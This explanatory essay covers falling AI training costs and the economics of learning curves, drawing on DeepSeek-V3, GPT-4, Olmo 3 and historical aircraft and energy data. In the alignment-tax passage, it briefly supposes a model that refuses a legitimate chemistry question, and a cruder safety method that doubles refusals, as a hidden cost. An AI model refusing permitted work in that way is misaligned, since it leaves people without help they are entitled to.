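# Why AI training and alignment techniques get cheaper

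## What is getting cheaper, and how the cost is counted

Training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, means passing trillions of words through a network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. The largest expense is usually compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the work takes. Training a model to a fixed level of performance costs less each year, even though frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, cost more each year to train. Alignment techniques are the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended, or to check or enforce that it does, and some of them also appear to be getting cheaper each year.

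The two trends are compatible because frontier developers aim each new run at a higher level of performance than any earlier run reached, and use far more compute to get there.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides the longest record of the rise. It estimates the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and finds that this cost grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2023 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most expensive, at $40 million. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a higher growth rate of 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI also estimates about $490 million for a later model, xAI's Grok 4. All of these are outside estimates, and the one for Grok 4 rests on 246 million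 chip-hours that Epoch AI inferred largely from xAI's often vague public statements.

Companies' accounts report spending, but in categories broader than training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the figure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. This spending covers research and serving customers as well as training.

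The fall in cost is harder to document, since nobody retrains the same model every year to measure it. Part of it comes from hardware. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, so a training run of unchanged size costs roughly a third less after a year. The rest has to come from methods that reach the same performance with less compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2.788 million chip-hours, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on somewhat better chips for comparable or worse results. This 11-fold gap comes from a single pair of models and may owe as much to Meta's choices as to progress in methods. For running a finished model, Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed performance milestone has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold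 a year, depending on the milestone.

Developers' bills rise because developers add operations faster than operations get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chips gives about 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold growth in cost. The periods differ, so the match is rough.

### The parts of the cost

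For a fixed level of performance, the cost breaks down like this:

> cost = compute needed ÷ (operations per dollar at peak speed × utilization) + data + staff + failed and exploratory runs

Algorithmic efficiency rises when better algorithms and data reach the same performance with fewer operations. Operations per dollar depend on hardware price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of chips provides. Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips.

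Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the first term of this sum to convert operation counts into dollars. For pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, they assume utilization of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The same run costs almost five times as much at the lowest utilization and highest price as at the highest utilization and lowest price, so outsiders' estimates of a training run's cost can vary widely.

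Suppose that training a model to some level of performance takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, that a dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁸ operations at peak speed, and that utilization is 25%. A dollar then buys 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in practice, and the run costs $10 million. Later, a better algorithm needs only half the compute. Researchers call this a compute-equivalent gain of 2, because matching its effect with the old algorithm would take twice the compute. Meanwhile, new chips deliver 1.5 times the operations per dollar. The run now takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 7.5 × 10¹⁷ per dollar, so it costs $3.3 million. The two gains multiply, so the cost falls by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Savings of 50% and 33% therefore combine to 67%, not the 83% that adding them would give.

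The multiplication applies only to the first term. If data, staff and exploratory runs cost another $5 million and that amount stays the same, the total drops from $15 million to $8.3 million, a factor of 1.8. (Exploratory runs also use chips, so they would probably get somewhat cheaper too.) A developer who uses the new chips and 5 times the original compute, roughly the yearly increase at frontier developers, pays $33 million for the run, even though the old level of performance now costs a third of what it did.

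Cottier and colleagues estimated that research and engineering staff, including their pay in shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Energy accounted for only 2% to 6%. They left out the cost of acquiring training data, though they consider it potentially significant. The cost of failures is hard to see from outside. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, mentions in passing that a round of training that needed about 18 hours of computing took several days because the cluster was unstable.

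### What a headline figure leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 drew wide attention because it seemed to come close to the leading models at a small fraction of their cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. This includes $5.328 million for pre-training, $238,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and $10,000 for post-training, the further training that shapes how a model answers.

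DeepSeek said that the sum covers "only the official training" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation, researchers remove or swap one component to measure what it contributes.) Because the sum is hours multiplied by rent, it also leaves out salaries and payments for data. In post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series of models into V3, which means that it trained V3 on their outputs. The table shows a low cost for post-training but leaves out the cost of creating the R1 models.

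DeepSeek's chip-hour figure looks credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) derives about 2.5 million hours from the model's size and a standard rule for how much data to train on. Its cost estimate is $2.9 million, compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mostly because it assumes a lower price, which works out to about $1.16 per chip-hour.

It is unclear how much the excluded research cost DeepSeek, but estimates exist for other developers. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based on evidence about GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure. Denain and Wu use company-wide spending and find that final runs make up a much smaller share. They accounted for 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.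 Some of the disagreement arises because company-wide spending includes basic research and models that are never released. If DeepSeek resembled these cases, its $5.6 million would rise to between $7 million and $22 million using the multiplier from Cottier and colleagues, or between $25 million and $58 million using the company-wide shares, with staff costs still excluded from both ranges.

Denain and Wu also point out that a company behind the frontier can skip much of this exploration by learning from others what works. A low total may therefore partly reflect research that a competitor paid for. Their data only weakly support this, since MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's share does not.

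The cost of a training run also depends on how the chips are counted. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Their $40 million is an amortized figure, which includes only the value the chips lost during the run, plus energy. Estimates based on public rental rates are about twice as high on average. Press reports can define training costs even more loosely. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, and Epoch AI takes that to mean all of the company's research compute.

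### Fixed quality, and prices

A cost has fallen only if the same quality can be had for less money, so a training run that costs half as much but yields a worse model doesn't count. This standard is hard to apply because no single number captures what a model can do. On the evaluations that DeepSeek published, V3 had the best mathematics results among models, open or closed, that do not write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but it trailed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual knowledge in English. Whether it matched those models more cheaply therefore depends on which test is used to compare them. Epoch AI's estimates of the fall in the cost of running models likewise range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending only on which performance milestone is chosen.

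Prices also differ from costs. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's filing that serving customers consumed 88 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. A price list would not have shown that change. Price cuts can also overstate gains in efficiency. Anthropic attributes the roughly 40% lower cost per task of its model Opus 5.5, compared with Opus 5, to both lower prices and better efficiency, so the customer's saving does not measure the efficiency gain alone.

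### The four costs of an alignment technique

The cost of an alignment technique can mean at least four things. One is the cost of developing it, which includes salaries and experiments. Once the technique works, developers can use it on every later model.

Applying an alignment technique to a particular model is a separate expense that recurs with each new model. For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers, the Olmo 3 team tried four optimizer settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour, compared with $2.75 million for training Olmo 3 32B at the same price. The team had to try several settings because theory offers little guidance on which ones will suit a new base model. This fine-tuning teaches general usefulness along with good behavior, so $74,000 is better treated as an upper limit on what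 the team spent on alignment in this step.

A third cost recurs with every query. Some developers have a second model screen every request and every answer, so the expense grows with traffic. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. A safeguard that added 1% to that bill would have cost about $24 million, several hundred times the cost of the Olmo 3 team's search.

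The fourth cost is lost capability. A model that refuses a legitimate question about chemistry, or scores lower on coding after safety training, is less useful, but this loss doesn't appear on any invoice. The extra cost or lost capability of an aligned model, compared with an unaligned one, is usually called the alignment tax. The four costs can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer might halve the price of safety training by using a cruder method and end up with a model that refuses twice as often, so the alignment tax may well have grown even though training became cheaper.

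### Experience and research

Economists who study falling costs distinguish two sources of improvement. One is production experience, which people gain as a by-product of making something repeatedly. This is called learning by doing. The other is targeted research, which is funded to find improvements, and its effect is called learning by searching.

DeepSeek-V3 drew on both production experience and targeted research. Two main components of its design came from its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2. One is a compressed form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another), and the other is a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few specialized parts of the network. DeepSeek had trained V2 as a product, and that production experience showed that both components work in a full-size model. The use of FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits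 where 16 are common, came from targeted research. FP8 speeds up training and saves memory, but its low precision can ruin a run, so DeepSeek's engineers built a framework for it and compared the results with 16-bit training.

Economists try to measure such effects with learning curves, equations that link unit cost to cumulative output, research, time or a mix of these. In practice, the categories overlap. V2's components came from research before they became part of DeepSeek's experience. DeepSeek also reports that it never had to return V3 to an earlier saved copy because training had gone wrong. Either practiced engineers or better numerical methods could explain that, and the table of chip-hours would look the same in both cases.

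## Learning-curve models, from cumulative output to research spending

The simplest learning curve links the cost of the next unit to the number of units produced so far:

> C = a × X^(−b)

Here C is the cost of a unit, X is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply cost falls. When cumulative output doubles from X to 2X, cost becomes a × (2X)^(−b), which is 2^(−b) times its earlier value. X drops out of that ratio, so every doubling lowers cost by the same percentage, whether a factory goes from 10 units to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. This percentage is the learning rate:

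> learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log C = log a − b log X. Analysts usually estimate b by fitting that line to past costs.

### Wright's airplanes

In 1936, T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, reported that the labor needed to build one more airplane fell by 20% each time the total number built doubled (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021, *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*). *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) explained to managers that on such a curve, the eighth plane takes 80% as much labor as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

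A learning rate of 20% corresponds to b = 0.322. If the first unit costs $100, later ones cost:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 | $80 | $64 | $51 | $41 | $33 | $26 | $11 |

Halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings, or 8.6 times the output. Later savings also take more output than earlier ones. The first extra unit cuts the cost by $20, while cutting it from $33 to $26 takes 32 more units.

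Some analysts apply the same equation to the average cost of all units so far. A US government guide to cost estimation, GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, associates this version with Wright. Suppose the first ten units cost $100 each on average, and this average falls 10% each time total output doubles. The first twenty units then average $90, so the second ten cost $80 each on average. Two analysts who report the same 10% learning rate can therefore predict different costs for the next unit if they use different versions of the equation.

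Wright had little data. One of his series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and another fewer than 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*. Mishina studied a much larger case, the B-17 bomber, of which Boeing built 6,981. The five planes that Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. A one-factor curve fitted to these data gives a learning rate of 27.9%.

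The fit doesn't explain why the hours fell. Wright mentioned more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more planes, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Mishina points out that this is nearly Adam Smith's list of the benefits of dividing labor in a pin factory, which depend on the scale of production. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts only one of these explanations as unambiguously organizational learning. The Boston Consulting Group nevertheless built its business on the claim that all costs fall by 20–30% per doubling, without limit. Thompson accepts the correlation as one of the best documented in economics but finds too little direct evidence that learning inside organizations produces it.

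### Cost as a function of time

A rival curve leaves output out altogether. Moore's law originally described the growing number of transistors on a chip, but economists use the name for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

> C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

C₀ is the cost at the start, t is time in years, and m is the yearly rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, add chance to this equation by modeling the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which moves each year by an average amount plus a random shock. Each year's change starts from the level the previous year reached, so cost has no tendency to return to an old trend line.

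In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed that the two curves can be the same curve. Suppose that cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g:

> X = X₀ × e^(gt)

Solving for time gives t = ln(X/X₀) / g. Putting this into the time-based equation gives

> C = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's equation with b = m/g. Anyone who plots cost against output will then find a good learning curve, even if cost would have fallen just as fast with the factories shut.

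Solar panels fit this pattern closely. In the data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, the logarithm of their price fell by 0.121 a year while that of cumulative output rose by 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, and fitting Wright's equation directly also gives an exponent of 0.38. Converted to ordinary percentages, that row and three others from the same dataset look like this:

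| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Growth in cumulative output per year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Milk | 2% | 0.7% | 83% |

Milk has by far the highest learning rate here and the slowest progress. (For milk, the dataset tracks a measure of performance instead of cost.) Its cumulative output takes about a century to double, so the equation attributes a century of progress to a single doubling. A learning rate is therefore little help in predicting how fast a cost will fall without the growth rate of output.

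### How well the curves forecast

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six equations on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting an equation to the data up to some past year, forecasting the years after it, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Wright's law did best, closely followed by Moore's law. The square root of the typical logarithmic error rose steadily, by about 2.5 percentage points for each additional year forecast. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between equations.

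The other equations did worse. One used only annual output, which assumes that economies of scale explain all of the fall in cost. Its short-term forecasts were poorer than those of Wright's law, which Nagy and colleagues take as a sign that cumulative output adds some information that annual output lacks. The gap was modest, though, so scale probably matters too. Another equation combined time with cumulative output. It fitted past data well but failed badly on new data, as is typical of a model with more parameters than its data can support. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final ranking.

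Lafond and colleagues explain why Wright's law and Moore's law are so hard to tell apart. Cumulative output is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If annual output grows by about 10% a year with random ups and downs, the growth rate of the total has only about 5% of the variance of annual output's growth rate. So even when an industry's production is erratic, its cumulative output grows close to exponentially, which Sahal's argument depends on. In hindcasts on 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, even though the test supplied it with the true future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

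Some studies don't find that the experience curve and a time trend perform equally well. Lafond and colleagues cite Alberth, who found the experience curve far better than a time trend, and Funk and Magee, who studied technologies that improved considerably before much had been produced.

Their formula for the expected error shows how much a short record costs. When output grows steadily and the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in log cost is

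> σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m here counts the yearly changes used for the estimate. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having misjudged the trend, and it takes over at long horizons because a wrong slope does more damage every year. For a technology as volatile as solar panels (σ = 0.145), a ten-year forecast based on 40 yearly changes has a standard error equivalent to a factor of about 1.7. With five yearly changes the factor is 2.2, and about one forecast in three would miss by more than that. The longest record of frontier training costs, from Cottier and colleagues, runs only from 2016 to 2023.

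The dataset draws on published experience curves, so it probably underrepresents technologies that never followed one. Its other weaknesses are that many of the series are prices for chemicals and that initial experience is often an estimate.

The choice of equation matters much more for decisions than these forecasts suggest. If Wright's law is causal, buying more solar panels makes later ones cheaper. If costs simply fall with time, waiting saves money, and Ouassou and colleagues note that a planning model built on this assumption may schedule no investment for a decade. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative output is well established but the causal link is not.

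### Adding research

A one-factor curve has no place for laboratories. If research made a product cheaper while production was growing, the curve credits production. The two-factor learning curve gives research a term of its own:

> C = a × X^(−b) × K^(−c)

K is the knowledge stock, a running total of past research. Some versions simply use cumulative spending. A more realistic version lets old research lose value and makes new research wait before it has an effect:

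> K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + R(t−L)

R is research spending in a year, L is the lag in years between spending and results, and δ is the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. With L = 3, money spent in 2020 first enters the stock in 2023. With δ = 10%, about 59% of it is left in 2028.

The exponent b now measures the effect of output with the knowledge stock held fixed, and c measures the effect of knowledge with output held fixed. Each converts to a percentage as before, so 1 − 2^(−b) is the rate of learning by doing and 1 − 2^(−c) the rate of learning by searching. To estimate them, economists take logarithms and regress log C on log X and log K, often with data from several countries so that the two don't move in step everywhere. (Work on AI more often relates research effort to gains in efficiency through a different equation.)

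Most published estimates come from energy technology. *The impact of R&D on innovation for wind energy* estimates that in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, the cost of wind power falls 5.4% with each doubling of cumulative capacity (learning by doing) and 12.6% with each doubling of the knowledge stock (learning by searching). If both double, cost falls to 0.946 × 0.874 = 0.827 of its old level, a drop of 17%. *Mills of progress grind slowly* (2021) finds lower rates for onshore wind in seven European countries, 2–3% for learning by doing and 7–9% for learning by searching.

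Both papers attribute a larger cost reduction to a doubling of research than to a doubling of output, but they disagree about where the learning happened. *The impact of R&D* explains the cost of building wind farms. *Mills of progress* measures the cost of the electricity and finds no significant learning in the installation part of that cost. The gains came from turbines producing a larger share of their maximum output over the year, which turbine prices alone would not show.

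*Mills of progress* reports that the assumed rate of obsolescence also has a large effect on the estimated learning-by-searching rate. Suppose a country has spent $100 million a year on research for so long that the knowledge stock has settled at R/δ. It then doubles its spending for five years, and cost falls by 5% as a result. If δ is 10%, the stock has risen by 41%, and the 5% saving implies a learning-by-searching rate of about 10%. If δ is 3%, the stock was much larger to begin with and has risen by only 14%, so the same saving implies a rate of about 24%. The two estimates use the same spending and cost data and differ only in how quickly knowledge is assumed to age, which nobody observes directly.

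One-factor estimates also vary widely. *Mills of progress* reports that published learning rates for onshore wind span about 40 percentage points. Ouassou and colleagues often find an uncertainty as large as the learning rate. One of their sources gives a rate of 18%, plus or minus 13 percentage points, for making hydrogen by electrolysis. At the low end of that range, 5%, ten doublings of cumulative output would leave 60% of the original cost, and at the high end, 31%, they would leave 2%.

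Researchers still use the one-factor curve mainly because figures for research spending are scarcer than figures for output. Jamasb (2007) warns that leaving research out can also distort the estimate of learning by doing. Bello and Reiner (2024), in *Experience Curves for Electrolysis Technologies*, try to reduce this distortion with a two-factor model that also allows for economies of scale and knowledge from elsewhere.

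Some researchers use the two-factor curve for planning instead. In *Experiments with a methodology to model the role of R&D expenditures*, Miketa and Schrattenholzer put one into a model of the world's electricity supply to work out how much research support a technology should get. The result can be no more reliable than the estimates of the curve's two exponents.

### Why a power law?

None of this explains why cost should fall by a constant percentage per doubling. Lafond and colleagues trace the economic literature on learning by doing to Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. Arrow treated learning as a by-product of investment. Each new machine gives people new problems to solve, and the next machine incorporates the solutions, so productivity rises even though nobody has paid for research. But Arrow took the power law from the aircraft data instead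 of deriving it.

John Muth derived one from random search. In his model, which McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, retell, a technology is a single component. Engineers keep proposing new designs at random and adopt one only when it is cheaper than the current design. Let the cost of each proposal be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a proposal has probability c of being cheaper, and a successful one lands on average at c/2. Cheap designs are therefore hard to beat, and each success saves less in absolute terms. After t proposals the expected cost is

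> c(t) = 1 / (1 + t)

The cost falls to a tenth of the maximum after 9 proposals and a hundredth after 99. When the number of proposals, t, is large, each doubling of t halves the cost, which is a learning rate of 50%.

Few real technologies improve that fast. McNerney and colleagues model slower progress by assuming that a technology has many components that depend on one another. Changing any component also changes the costs of d − 1 others, as when a new engine forces changes to the wing and the fuel system. Engineers pick a component, redraw the costs of all d affected components at random, and keep the result only if the total falls. Because all d draws have to turn out well together, the chance of success is proportional to c^d when costs are evenly spread. Halving the cost cuts that chance to a half when d = 1 and to an eighth when d = 3.

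The model also has a parameter γ for how rare cheap versions of a single component are, with γ = 1 for evenly spread costs. The chance of success is then proportional to c^(γd), and each success saves an amount proportional to c, so cost falls at a rate proportional to c^(γd+1). Solving that equation gives a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent

> b = 1 / (γd)

When γd = 3, the learning rate is 21%, close to Wright's figure. The total number of components affects only how long the technology takes to reach the curve, not the exponent.

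In most designs, some components are connected to more of the others. Engineers can improve a component by working on it directly or by working on another component that affects it, and the route that disturbs the fewest components is the most likely to succeed. The component whose best route involves the most components improves slowest and eventually dominates the total cost. McNerney and colleagues simulate a design in which one component's best route involves four components, while no other component needs more than two. With γ = 1, the long-run learning rate is 16%, compared with 29% for a design in which the worst case is two. Costs also fall erratically, staying flat for long stretches and then dropping suddenly when someone improves the slowest-improving component.

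The match with Wright's 20% is weak evidence for the model, since a suitable choice of γd would reproduce any learning rate. The model does give a reason to expect tightly coupled designs to improve slowly, and engineers could check this against real designs. In the model, costs fall with the number of attempts at improvement, so it produces a learning curve only if attempts rise in proportion to output. A laboratory that made the same attempts without selling anything would reduce its costs by the same amount.

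In both models, there is always a cheaper design left to find. But if part of a product's cost can't fall, the curve flattens. If 80% of the cost follows a 20% learning rate and the rest is fixed, ten doublings of output bring the total down to 29% of its original level, compared with 11% if there were no fixed part. The curve flattens less when all parts improve but at different speeds. Ouassou and colleagues describe an analysis of electrolysis cells by Böhm and colleagues, in which one fast-improving part, the bipolar plates, made up 51% of the initial cost. After a thousandfold increase in output, the plates' share was 24%, and the learning rate of the whole cell had dropped because slower-improving parts now made up most of the cost.

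### Forgetting and spillovers

Wright's equation treats experience as permanent and as belonging only to the producer that gained it, but both assumptions can be wrong. At Boeing's Seattle plant, hours per B-17 rose from 15,316 in August 1944 to 21,357 in December as the plant cut production and prepared to build another bomber. Cumulative output was still growing, so a one-factor curve would have predicted that hours would keep falling.

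Economists allow for forgetting by replacing cumulative output with a stock of experience E that decays, much like the knowledge stock:

> E(t) = (1 − φ) × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here q is output in a period and φ is the share of experience lost. If output holds steady, E levels off at q/φ and cost stops falling, however many units the firm has made. If output drops far enough, cost rises.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* finds this pattern at a maker of commercial aircraft. The firm's costs contradict the simple learning curve and strongly support one in which experience depreciates. Only part of the experience with one generation of aircraft carried over to the next. The evidence from wartime shipbuilding is weaker. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used archival records to account for changes in what the yards were building, and found much less forgetting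 than earlier work had reported, possibly none. A change of product can evidently look like a loss of skill. Where forgetting does occur, a lower learning rate isn't enough to account for it, because learning and forgetting affect competition between firms in distinct ways, as Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues show in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*.

Spillovers occur when one firm's experience lowers another firm's costs. A simple version gives each firm an effective experience of

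> own cumulative output + θ × cumulative output of all other firms

where θ is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if everything does. Take five firms of equal size with a learning rate of 20%. If one of them doubles its cumulative output and θ is 0, its own cost falls by 20% and its rivals gain nothing. If θ is 1, the industry's shared experience rises by only a fifth, and all five see costs fall by about 6%. The firm that paid for the extra output has gained no advantage, so it has less reason to produce early in order to learn. Research spills over too. Denain and Wu's suggestion that AI companies behind the frontier can skip exploration by learning from others is an example.

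Spillovers can also cross from one industry to another. Ouassou and colleagues attribute much of the historical improvement in solar panels to the semiconductor industry, whose output is not included in cumulative solar production. A one-factor curve counts that progress as an effect of producing solar panels.

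## Why cost data alone rarely separate experience from research

A one-factor curve leaves out every cause of falling cost except cumulative output. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, criticized this omission with a simple model in which unit cost depends on both cumulative output X and time t:

> C = C₀ × X^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here b measures the true effect of experience, and a is the yearly rate at which cost would fall even if cumulative output did not grow. Research, better machines from suppliers and ideas from other industries can all contribute to a.

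Suppose that b is 0.10, that other causes cut cost by 5% a year, and that output, and with it cumulative output, grows 20% a year (all in logarithmic terms). Cost then falls by 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 7% a year. An analyst who fits a one-factor curve divides that 7% by the 20% growth in output. With g for the growth rate, the result is

> fitted exponent = b + a/g = 0.10 + 0.05/0.20 = 0.35

This corresponds to a learning rate of about 21.5%, close to Wright's figure for airplanes, when the true rate is about 6.7%. The curve would fit the past data perfectly. But if a government relied on it and paid for an extra doubling of output, the price of a $100 product would fall only to $93 instead of the expected $78.

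The error, a/g, is larger when output grows slowly. The same technology would appear to have a learning rate of 34% if output grew at 10%, but 14% if output grew at 40%.

### Causes that grow together

The obvious remedy is to add a time trend to the equation and estimate a and b together. With steady growth this doesn't work, because many combinations fit equally well:

| Experience exponent b | Other causes a | Yearly fall in cost at 20% growth | Yearly fall in cost at 10% growth |
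|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

A century of data at a steady 20% growth rate would separate experience from research no better than a decade would. The data can distinguish the two only if the growth rate changes.

Production fluctuates, but cumulative output smooths out most of the fluctuations. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines contracts for the US Army Air Forces between January 1942 and January 1944. The monthly growth rate of production typically varied by 4.7 percentage points around its average, while that of cumulative output varied by only 0.6. With so little variation, estimates of the effect of experience become unstable. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend changes some experience exponents more than tenfold. Papineau found that adding a time trend greatly reduced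 the estimated effect of experience for renewable energy in several countries.

Replacing the time trend with a measure of research doesn't solve the problem if research grows steadily too. If output grows 20% a year and the knowledge stock grows 15%, an exponent of 0.35 for output and zero for research explains the 7% fall in cost. An exponent of 0.20 for each explains it equally well, since 0.20 × 20% + 0.20 × 15% is also 7%. Söderholm and Sundqvist tried equations for renewable energy that included output, research and time. The time trend tended to absorb the effect of research, while the estimate for experience stayed fairly stable, so the research estimate may be the more fragile of the two.

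Ouassou and colleagues point out that if research and output are strongly correlated, the question of which one lowered costs is mainly philosophical, because a one-factor curve still predicts cost. This is a good defense of the curve as long as research and output keep growing together, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to spend the next million dollars on a laboratory or on a larger order.

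Estimates of how much research lowers costs also depend on the assumed delay between spending and results. Suppose a company doubles its research budget in 2015 and opens a second factory in 2018, the year its costs drop. An analyst who assumes a three-year delay will attribute at least part of the drop to research, while one who assumes a one-year delay will see no effect in 2016 and credit the factory. If research spending had instead grown at a constant percentage rate, the analysts could not infer the delay from the cost data, because shifting an exponential curve by three years only multiplies it by a constant.

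### Reverse causation, scale, quality and margins

Lower costs can also raise cumulative output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose a product's cost falls 5% a year entirely because of outside research, and its price equals its cost. If each 1% cut in price raises sales by 2%, output grows 10% a year. The fitted exponent is then 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, a learning rate of 29%, but it measures how customers respond to prices, since experience contributed nothing.

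In Nordhaus's model, if experience is the only thing that lowers cost, the fitted exponent equals b however strongly customers respond to price. When other things also lower cost, that response biases the estimate. Adding a time trend doesn't fully remove the bias, because sales also jump in years when cost happens to drop sharply. Lafond and colleagues cite a simulation by Thompson in which cost depended only on time and on shocks that persisted from one period to the next. When demand responded to price, the usual regression still showed an effect of experience.

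Economies of scale are also hard to separate from experience. A bigger factory can make each unit more cheaply even if nobody in it learns anything, and under steady growth annual output rises at the same rate as cumulative output. A fall in production helps separate the two effects, because savings from scale disappear while experience remains, at least until people forget. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring, yet labor hours per car kept falling almost throughout. This is evidence against scale as the main explanation, but not against a trend of improvement over time regardless of output. At Boeing's Seattle plant, by contrast, Mishina found that productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled production down, and rejected cumulative output as a cause of its gains. Lafond and colleagues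 say this finding does not generalize in their data.

Unit costs can mislead when the product changes. A manufacturer may reduce cost by making a worse product, or spend research money on a better one that costs more to make. Dosi and colleagues found that research-intensive sectors in India tended to have negative learning rates, meaning that unit costs rose with cumulative output. One interpretation is that the research improved quality, which an analyst who looked only at unit cost would miss.

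Many learning curves also use prices because companies keep their costs secret. If a new product sells for 50% above cost, and competition later cuts that markup to 10%, its price falls 27% with no change in cost. If output doubled twice in that time, the fall would look like a learning rate of 14%.

### Wartime orders as a natural experiment

Separating the effects of experience and research requires output that changes for reasons unrelated to cost and does not grow at a steady rate. US military production in the Second World War comes close to meeting both conditions. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Price was one of the criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but the War Production Board's list of March 1942 had only three criteria: fast delivery, reserving the best facilities for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery.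 Orders later leveled off and fell as battlefield needs changed.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets from this period. One has 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit, mostly for aircraft. Another gives the unit cost of 523 military products at an early and a late date, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third tracks contract prices by branch of the War Department. The correlation between cumulative output and time ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, compared with more than 0.90 in an earlier study of the chemical industry. These correlations are still high, but low enough to estimate the separate effects of output and time.

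The table converts their exponents to learning rates, first with experience alone in the equation and then with a time trend added:

| Data | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of cost decline due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving out the time trend raises the learning rate in every row, as Nordhaus's argument implies. Experience still has a substantial effect in all three, and once the equation includes experience and time, monthly output adds almost nothing. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that outside progress and production experience mattered about equally.

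The labor data support this conclusion best. In the contract prices, neither experience nor time has a statistically significant effect when the equation includes only those two. When each branch has its own trend, the effect of experience disappears, although the margin of error still includes the original estimate.

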